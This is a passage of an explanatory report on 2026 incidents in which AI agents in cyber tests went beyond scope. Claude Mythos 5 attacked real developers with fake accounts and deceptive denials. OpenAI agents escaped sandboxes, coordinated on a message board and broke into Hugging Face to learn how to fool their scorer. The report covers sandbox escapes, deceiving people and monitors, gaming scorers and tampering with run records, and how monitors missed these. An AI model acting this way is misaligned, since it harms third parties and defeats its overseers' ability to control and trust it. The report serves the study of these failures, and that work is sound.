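Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, though the surrounding text expressed no such doubt. In one case, the model wrote about a simulated payment page while the description referred to a real one. Internal signs of uncertainty were also slightly more common in sentences that called the environment simulated (11.6% of positions) than in comparable text (8.2%).

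These results are suggestive at best. The autoencoder's descriptions can contain fabricated details, and even an accurate description shows only that the activations contained some information, not that the model used it. Some descriptions referred to "building a justification for continuing", but this may just describe the text, because the model was writing an argument for carrying on at the time. Anthropic treats the findings as inconclusive on their own, but gives them some weight because they are consistent with the results of the follow-up questions.

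There is good evidence that Mythos 5 misjudged its situation in a way that suited its task, and very good evidence that its stated belief did not control its behaviour as the July explanation required. The evidence on whether the model "really knew" is much weaker, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

### Possible causes in training

Anthropic did not find a single cause, but it now says that removing a few early training tasks from Mythos 5 was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The tasks were meant to teach appropriate limits, for example by giving the model an impossible task and rewarding it only for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version with these tasks and another without them, and had also penalised the second version for asking the user unnecessary questions. The second version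 did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it.

A later experiment supports this. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further with more of these tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5.

Simulated training tasks may have contributed too. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying that its surroundings were simulated. In one, it justified using a colleague's credit card by saying, correctly, that it was in a sandbox. But a model that spends most of its training in simulations may come to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure. This habit became less common during Mythos 5's training but did not disappear.

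Biased reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Several older Claude models scored worse than Mythos 5 on the same ten-point scale but took severely harmful actions far less often in the tests Anthropic built next.

### Recreating the incidents

Seven runs are too few to show how a model usually behaves, so Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents. In the first set of tests, an automated auditor gave each model a misconfigured capture-the-flag task that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In the second set, the tasks were ordinary technical work, including software and data engineering, and Anthropic counted attempts to get past the sandbox when the task could not otherwise be finished.

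| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but in the hacking exercise they did no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 therefore looks more like an exception than a stage in steady progress. Progress is much clearer in the sandbox tests. Anthropic's text describes Mythos 5 as the worst there too, although Sonnet 4.6 did worse according to Anthropic's own figures.

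The absolute rates are hard to interpret because the auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour, and because nobody knows how often an agent in ordinary use is given an impossible task with unclear limits. The bigger problem is that the recreation was a simulation. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. A language model wrote the auditor's messages, and if they read that way, noticing it is good judgement rather than bias.

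Mythos 5 also described its surroundings as at least partly fake in every harmful run. But in 24% of those runs, it accepted that the infrastructure was real and reasoned that the people it met were bots or actors. This justification is more worrying because an agent could use it almost anywhere.

A low rate in a recognisable simulation would not be fully reassuring either, since a model might behave well only when it suspects a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or awareness of being evaluated.

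Anthropic also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its released models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This is some evidence that rewarding shortcuts in training can lead to much more serious misconduct.

### How narrow the behaviour was

Anthropic considers the incidents serious but thinks the misalignment was narrow. Every model kept working on its assigned exercise, and none tried to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence of what it had done. Two of the models made some attempt to stop. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are running.

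The evidence about goals is strong. All four cases involve a means that nobody had requested, but none shows a goal unrelated to the task. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency, which resembles the mining attributed to ROME, but in this case the transcript shows that the money was for a phone number, which the model needed to open an account, publish the package and get the flag.

The behaviour may not be limited to hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of the sandbox tests, which involved ordinary technical work, and Anthropic concludes that the behaviour is not unique to hacking. Probing a sandbox is milder than attacking a company, but the PocketOS agent had also met an obstacle during routine work and turned to a credential it was not meant to use.

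Anthropic found that its usual cyber classifiers would have stopped all three incidents it studied closely. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks actions before they run, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research prototype's, perhaps because the prototype's run looked so much like a normal exercise.

A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left the tool calls and results, the figure rose to about 50%. Mythos 5 had argued in its chain of thought that everything was simulated, which misled the monitor as well as the model. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5 wrote this to deceive the monitor, but biased reasoning can evidently hide misconduct even when the model isn't trying to hide it.

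Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which trained the models. It has published a redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can check part of the evidence. It also signed an agreement for METR to independently investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. METR does not appear to have published any findings from that investigation by early December 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published an assessment for METR in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it was based solely on Anthropic's August risk report.

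The closest outside check concerns a separate incident in AISI's own tests, which Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran simulated versions of that incident for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating people as simulated. It also often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. These problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but other companies' models showed similar results.

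## UK government tests with open internet access

AISI deliberately connected its tests to the internet, whereas Irregular and Anthropic had not known that their test environment was connected. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of AISI's agents used the connection to target strangers. None of them broke out of the sandbox or attacked AISI's other systems, so the incident shows what agents did with access they had been given.

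To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. Each agent had to find a flag inside the simulated networks, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The standing prompt, which Järviniemi and colleagues reproduce, described the task as a capture-the-flag competition and included the instruction "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". Mythos 5's notes on the task list a few parts of the test network as off limits, but AISI had set no limits on what agents could do on the internet.

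### The attack on an open-source project

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack*, putting malicious code into software that the real target is expected to install. It searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words related to the exercise's theme. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it mistook two developers unconnected with the exercise for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches. Socket's *UK Cyber Test* explains that the agent expected an automated update inside the range to download the developers' program once they released a new version. The program had nothing to do with AISI or the range, so even a successful attack would probably have been useless for the task.

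The agent opened a GitHub account under a false identity and proposed a fix for a crash in an open-source project, with malicious code hidden inside it. A maintainer had to accept the fix before it became part of the project. SC Media reports that Sinan Can Demir warned the maintainer that the fix contained malware. The agent denied it and used a second account to back up the denial. According to a summary of the model's reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting the second comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It then used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification. The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

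It also tried to reach the developers directly. It emailed both developers under invented identities and sent five file transfers to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. It planted instructions for such tools in a bug report and left the next AI agent a fake bot message that the change was approved and ready to merge.

The maintainer refused the change. A suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access, but AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. It concedes that several attempts failed only narrowly, and that human vigilance stopped them rather than a technical barrier.

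AISI's broad permissions gave the agent internet access, but the agent also tried to bypass restrictions set by third parties. It used Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the Tor traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the misconduct began, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

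### Rates and shared accounts

AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained over 212,000 messages according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the tests, spread over 10 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

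Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, but counting actions exaggerates how widespread the problem was. A reader's summary of the technical report, posted in the comments on Schneier (2026), *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, attributes seven of the actions to a single run, the one described above.

Even the shares are rough estimates. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and below 1% to about 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no incidents, but they averaged fewer than nine runs each, so this is weak evidence about any one of them. A model that misbehaved in 21% of its runs would still have about a one-in-eight chance of completing nine runs without incident.

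The runs were not independent, however. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. NSFOCUS describes a shared repository that agents used as a message board. It says one agent wrote rules there for the others, reminding them of a shared limit on requests and asking them to pass on any solutions.

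An agent that finds a working account and instructions for using it has much less to do than one that starts from nothing. Suppose that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 10% of runs when it found no such traces and in 40% when it did. If it found them in 16 of its 43 runs, the expected number of runs with misconduct would be

27 × 0.10 + 16 × 0.40 = 9.1

which is almost exactly what AISI observed, though the rate for an agent working alone would be less than half the 21% in the table. These inputs are invented, and the traces may have mattered much less. But the measured rate mixes what Mythos 5 does unaided with what it does after finding another agent's leftovers, and ordinary confidence intervals don't allow for that.

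### Persistence, faulty tasks and missing rules

AISI mainly blames the agent's persistence. This fits the main attack, in which every step served the assigned goal, even if poorly. Persistence doesn't explain why the agents behaved so differently, with 112 of the 122 runs staying within scope and 10 going outside it.

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets after AISI gave them open internet access and turned off the classifiers. The set-up did make the attacks possible, and AISI admits it should have reconsidered the risk sooner as models improved. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which also had open internet access and its classifiers turned off, misbehaved in only one run.

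In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task appear to the agent to be unsolvable within the intended scope. According to the reader's summary, some runs on the newer, harder range used instructions written for the older one. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks lead models to use more transgressive methods. Anthropic's incidents provide some support for this, since two of the four models involved had lost access to their targets.

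The faulty prompts can't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, because the agent also took them in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. The faults may still have made misconduct more common. AISI could estimate this by comparing misconduct rates in runs with faulty prompts and runs with correct ones, though with ten cases the estimate would be crude. A solvable task can also be too hard for the agent. According to the same reader, Mythos 5 didn't capture the flag in any of the runs where it misbehaved. After a day of failed attempts, an agent may be under similar pressure whether or not a solution exists.

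The lack of explicit limits on internet use may also have contributed. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, includes it among the five possible factors in AISI's technical report. Schneier, a security writer, read the prompt and concluded that the models had "found loopholes in the rules" without breaking any.

The comparison is partly fair, since the exclusions in Mythos 5's notes covered only the test network. But a ban on attacking certain machines doesn't normally imply permission to attack all others. If a client hired a security consultant to test three office networks and didn't mention any other systems, the consultant would not conclude that they were allowed to trick a stranger into installing malware.

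### Replays with clearer rules

AISI later tested whether clearer limits would have changed Mythos 5's behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues took the compressed summary of its run from just before it submitted the malicious change, edited the summary, and let the model continue from there. Another program simulated the results of the model's tool calls, so nothing reached the internet.

With all 16 edits, the summary stated that the developers were outside the authorised targets, that the attack would affect real people, and that nothing in the range used their software. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. After the researchers added a section headed with an order not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

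These results are hard to reconcile with Schneier's reading. The edits had already closed the loophole by placing the developers out of scope, but Mythos 5 continued anyway. Only an outright ban on the attack in the summary stopped it most of the time. However, the summary contradicted itself by still listing the attack among the next steps. It also looked like the model's own notes, whereas operators would normally put such a rule in the prompt, where the model might be more likely to follow it.

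The direct order clearly helped, but it still failed in 3 of 25 replays, a poor record for a rule about attacking real people. With so few replays, the underlying failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. An operator could not safely rely on the instruction alone, whatever Mythos 5 believed about the developers. That belief is as hard to establish here as in Anthropic's incidents. AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. AISI is introducing finer controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that the intended solution works.

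### A hundred similar scenarios

The original 122 runs involved one kind of task and one unlucky choice of target. To test whether the behaviour was more general, AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and gave the model a chance to attack somebody outside the stated scope. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its chain of thought when it did not go through with an attack.

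| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
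| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Mythos 5 again did far worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, this time in hundreds of runs where the models could not find accounts from other runs, so the July gap is unlikely to have been just luck or shared traces. The 60% is not a corrected version of the 21%, because AISI wrote these scenarios to elicit the behaviour and started every run after a string of failures.

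GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mostly because it predicted that the attack would be impractical. A more capable model with the same disposition might find a workable attack. AISI suggests that greater capability partly explains why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, since it reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

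GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 did much worse in the replays of the July incident than in the scenarios, and both frequently continued the attack. In the replays, the attack was already under way, with a GitHub account and a list of next steps, whereas in the scenarios a model had to come up with an attack itself. Other differences between the tests may explain some of the gap, but it is a reason to worry about agents that continue the work of a less cautious agent, as some did in July.

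GPT-6 Astra's 32% is harder to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may therefore have behaved differently than it would on the real internet. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), an earlier AISI study, found that the model often reasoned about the task's scope before attacking, and sometimes wrongly concluded that a target was in scope.

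AISI can't tell how much of the newest Claude models' improvement comes from recognising that they are being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer models considered this much more often.

Most of this analysis also depends on one model, Claude Opus 5, which ran the scenarios and classified the results, including its own. Anthropic examined the July incident separately and also judged Mythos 5's behaviour to be severe (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*), but Anthropic has an interest in the finding. AISI has arranged to give METR the transcripts for an independent review, though METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026.

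## How OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face

Unlike AISI, which deliberately connected its agents to the internet, OpenAI meant to keep its agents offline. In July 2026 they got out of their sandboxes, found one another and broke into Hugging Face together. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, this is still the most severe case of its kind the company has found among its own models.

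The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks based on real flaws in popular software. Each agent starts from a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, one that runs code the target's security should not allow (*ExploitGym*, 2026). The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a flag. Agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

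OpenAI tested two models on these tasks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The other was an internal research model of similar scale that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Both ran without cyber classifiers or the other safeguards that make such behaviour much rarer in OpenAI's products.

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through Artifactory, a package repository that OpenAI hosted on its own network. Many sandboxes shared it, and Artifactory is not designed to hide one user's activity from another.

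### Notes in a package repository

The events that led to the break-in began two months earlier, during training. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it could not reach Google Drive. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the documents. The attempt failed but left a file in the repository.

Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database file and guessed that an agent elsewhere might have it. It left a note in the repository: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes on 13 May and began writing their own.

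The agents could use the repository as a message board without breaking anything, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials with overly broad permissions that let them write to it. By 26 May, however, agents had also broken a boundary. Information on the board had helped them find a flaw that let them send requests to outside websites through Artifactory.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights through a flaw in how Artifactory renewed login tokens. They used these rights to run their own commands on the repository until 4 July, when the volume of their activity knocked it offline. OpenAI rebuilt the repository, which wiped the board, and blocked the flaw that had given them control. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

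### Six days in July

Just after midnight on 8 July, an agent used a different flaw in the rebuilt repository to reach a public website. By that evening, agents had a new message board, this time writing their messages as folder names.

The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, because the target program discarded the output of the faulty code. It asked other agents for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

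On 9 July, agents took over a computing environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone on the internet. The environment gave them a more convenient way to work online. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it was connected to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym.

The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face login credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to disclose private files, including credentials for its live systems. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on one of the servers. In under 13 hours, agents went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's *workers*, the processes that handle datasets, and downloaded four private code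 repositories.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that investigators later identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Nobody has publicly explained why, but the investigators think an outside process probably terminated them. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it may have been luck that they stopped. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

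The known damage was limited. Axios reports that the only customer assets the agents accessed were solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym challenges, stored in five datasets. Hugging Face also lost credentials and some internal data. When Scientific American published *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the company had found no evidence that its public models had been changed.

### Warnings before and after the break-in

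OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour three times before the attack.

| Date | What staff saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No response reported |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
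| 5 July | Signs, after the outage, that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Rebuilt the repository and resumed tests two days later |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of an intrusion | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity from Artifactory's accounts | Began stopping ExploitGym |

Agents running a different internal model caused the last of these alerts. Like AISI's agents, they could start from what earlier agents had left behind. They found key material that the July attackers had left in the repository, used it to regain administrator access, and then moved into OpenAI's own cloud systems.

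OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion. The discovery came nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and 55 days after staff first noticed the board. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

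The decision on 27 June is hard to defend in hindsight, because responders had identified both the board and the use of Artifactory to reach other systems two weeks before agents used the same combination against Hugging Face. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not recognise the board's significance in early July. The company treated the July outage as a security problem and fixed flaws in the software, but did not change the models or the impossible tasks. At first it saw even the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security issue, and only later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents changed in much the same way.

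OpenAI may also have received a more general warning. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed top executives months earlier with concerns about how OpenAI monitored its newest models during testing. According to the Times, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The quoted passage does not show that the executives knew about the message board.

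Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that the test seemed poorly sandboxed and monitored. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, considered the testing normal but said that models had become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But an alert only helps if somebody acts on it, and the June alert had reached people who understood much of what was happening. OpenAI also has a new rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes, and this rule may therefore matter as much as the monitor.

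### How outsiders investigated

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives the scale of the activity. About 1,200 agents used the main board, posting over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack were running the internal research model, and about 5% were running GPT-5.6 Sol.

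The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The first sets of transcripts they received turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI gave them far more on the last visit, and METR estimates that the final data covers a little over 90% of what agents did on the main board between 7 and 13 July.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the board's origins in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own cloud systems. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern or what else the agents might have been willing to do. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, but METR says none of the removals was important to its conclusions, except in cases it marks. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of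 free model use for the analysis.

The investigators couldn't run the research model either, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. So they couldn't resample its runs, as Anthropic did with its own models, to see which changes would have stopped it. Their evidence about causes comes almost entirely from what the agents did and wrote at the time.

There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to search and summarise it. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the perspective of the agent they were studying. In one case, an attacker had disguised malicious code as a harmless test, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied. Claims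 about motives need more caution than the counts of agents and messages, which are fairly reliable.

### Answers or the scorer

OpenAI and the outside investigators agree that the agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, but differ on what they were looking for at Hugging Face. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and had gone there for the test's answers. Its August technical report also describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

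METR thinks learning how the scorer worked was the more important motive. Within hours of the main board's creation, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the target. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Hugging Face seemed likely to have records of other runs that could reveal how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

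Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face largely to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. An agent could have passed by simply submitting the flag it had worked out. Some agents also tampered with the records of their own runs, again mainly to fool the scorer they imagined, though METR found only small, obvious tests of such tampering.

METR's evidence for the motive comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the reasons each agent gave in its chain of thought. It found that 97 agents were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

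The difference is smaller than it sounds, because an agent might have wanted other transcripts in order to learn about the scorer. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed challenge solutions fits OpenAI's account, but what agents managed to take is weak evidence of what they most wanted. METR's account is somewhat more convincing because it explains why agents that already had their flags, and believed their tasks were impossible, kept going.

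The agents' motive affects what would have prevented the attack. If they wanted answers, keeping the answers off Hugging Face might have been enough. If they wanted to understand the scorer, they could have targeted any system that seemed likely to contain a clue. Some of them hoped that Hugging Face hosted part of the scorer itself.

The agents used methods that nobody had requested, and they broke through boundaries at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that the system had not gone rogue but had cheated to do what it was asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant going far beyond what OpenAI intended. He reasonably objected to Woodward's argument because OpenAI had asked for a particular kind of solution, and attacking another company was plainly not an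 acceptable way to get it.

The agents seem to have known this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators checked 10 to 30 transcripts for agents that had decided the attack was part of the task, and found none. OpenAI's agents often acknowledged that they were out of bounds and carried on, whereas Claude Mythos 5 had argued at length that the real internet was a simulation.

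### Impossible tasks and long runs

Many of the agents on the board had tasks that they could not complete as instructed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that around 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI checked its own results and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, while the other 700 made up only 7%. Dividing each share by the number of tasks behind it gives

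(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 solved tasks.

This is strong evidence that unsolved tasks led agents to the board, but it doesn't show that impossibility alone had such a large effect. An agent that can't solve its task may keep running for days, which gives it many more chances to find the board than an agent that solves its task and stops. Some of the 198 tasks may also be very hard rather than impossible.

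Having an impossible task was also not enough by itself to make an agent join the main board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were at least 20,000, spread evenly over the tasks, more than 4,400 had an unsolved one. Only about 1,200 agents joined the board, so most agents with an unsolved task evidently did not.

Persistence helps explain which agents joined the board. OpenAI set different limits on how much its agents could reason, and found that those with higher limits were more likely to join. It says its models rarely gave up on a task and often turned to more forbidden methods as they continued.

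The relationship with reasoning limits is weaker evidence for that last claim than it may seem. Suppose that an agent has the same 1% chance of finding the board in every hour it works. After ten hours, its chance of having found it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰

or about 10%, and after 50 hours it is about 39%. The rate of participation would rise with running time even if the agent became no more reckless. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would need to show that agents were more likely to start looking for a way out in their later hours than in their earlier ones.

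OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has the heading "Difficult tasks without a safe exit". Anthropic has better evidence that an exit matters, because its research prototype abandoned a broken task in every replay where it could do so without penalty. OpenAI's technical report describes no similar experiment.

### What training had rewarded

The research model had shown some of this behaviour before July. OpenAI used a model to review the chains of thought from its past training runs and found that agents had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when the expected tools were missing or broken.

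In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular update time. The agent could not set the time through the site. It explored its environment, discovered that its browser had unrestricted control of the machine, and used that control to change the time. The scorer rewarded the run because the result was correct.

OpenAI found a comparable pattern in how agents communicated. It trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, but some agents learned to exchange messages through other shared systems even when the tool was switched off. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

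The research model had also trained while the original Artifactory board existed. OpenAI's rebuild of the repository removed the board's messages but not anything the model had learned from using a board, which may be why the rebuild had so little effect. Agents had a new board running within two days, and many that found it immediately understood how to post.

Even so, OpenAI's evidence shows a habit growing during training and then appearing in the attack, but doesn't prove that one caused the other. A more capable model might also probe more successfully for other reasons. A better test would be to train two copies of the model, one with the flawed tasks and one without, and compare their behavior on ExploitGym. Anthropic came closer to this with a simplified version of the attack, which only its model deliberately trained to reward hack carried out. Together, the results make training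 a likely cause, although how much it contributed is unknown.

### Requests from other agents

Agents on the board exchanged tips and also assigned each other work. One agent, whose large budget let it work for a long time, took over the notes of the agent that had started the board. It sent hundreds of assignments to others, which METR estimates was about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had at some point received work that could be traced back to it.

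Some agents accepted work that could ruin their own runs. For example, to learn about the scorer, an agent might set up a program to send information to the board after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped. The program could interfere with scoring, and the agent would never see the result. Other agents recruited volunteers for such experiments, usually agents that were nearly out of budget or believed the scorer would reject them anyway. When one agent hesitated, another urged it to honour its commitment because the information could save hundreds of others.

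This makes the case harder to classify than Anthropic's. An agent that gives up its own chance of passing to help other agents is no longer pursuing its assigned task in the ordinary sense. But it is still helping with the goal OpenAI gave every agent on the board, and many volunteers thought they had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained the model to collaborate. The behaviour looks more like teamwork that went beyond its intended limits than the start of a separate project.

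The board helped the attack grow. After one agent showed that it could extract files from Hugging Face, over 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board at that point soon stopped what they were doing and joined in. One agent's reasoning combined several of the causes: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Direct requests only partly explain this. Among the 100 agents whose motives GPT-5.6 Sol labelled, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour and 21 mentioned helping peers, but far more mentioned what they hoped to find.

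Agents seldom restrained one another, but in one case an agent considered emailing a researcher from the hijacked computing environment to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the board for permission. The agent that had uploaded the malicious dataset objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent dropped the plan. A different agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. No agent tried to warn a human, and in about 1,300 transcripts METR found at most six that considered it.

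Nearly all the agents on the board joined the attack, but they were not a random sample. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Such agents may have been unusually easy to persuade, so their behavior can't show how an ordinary agent would respond to the same messages.

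### Cheating that spreads between agents

An experiment can avoid this problem by controlling which agents see others cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments at Harvard Business School, with 20,111 agents and six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The only way to pass the test was to write code that produced the wrong answer it expected, which the instructions prohibited. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

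In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier work, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected. The table combines results from several experiments.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
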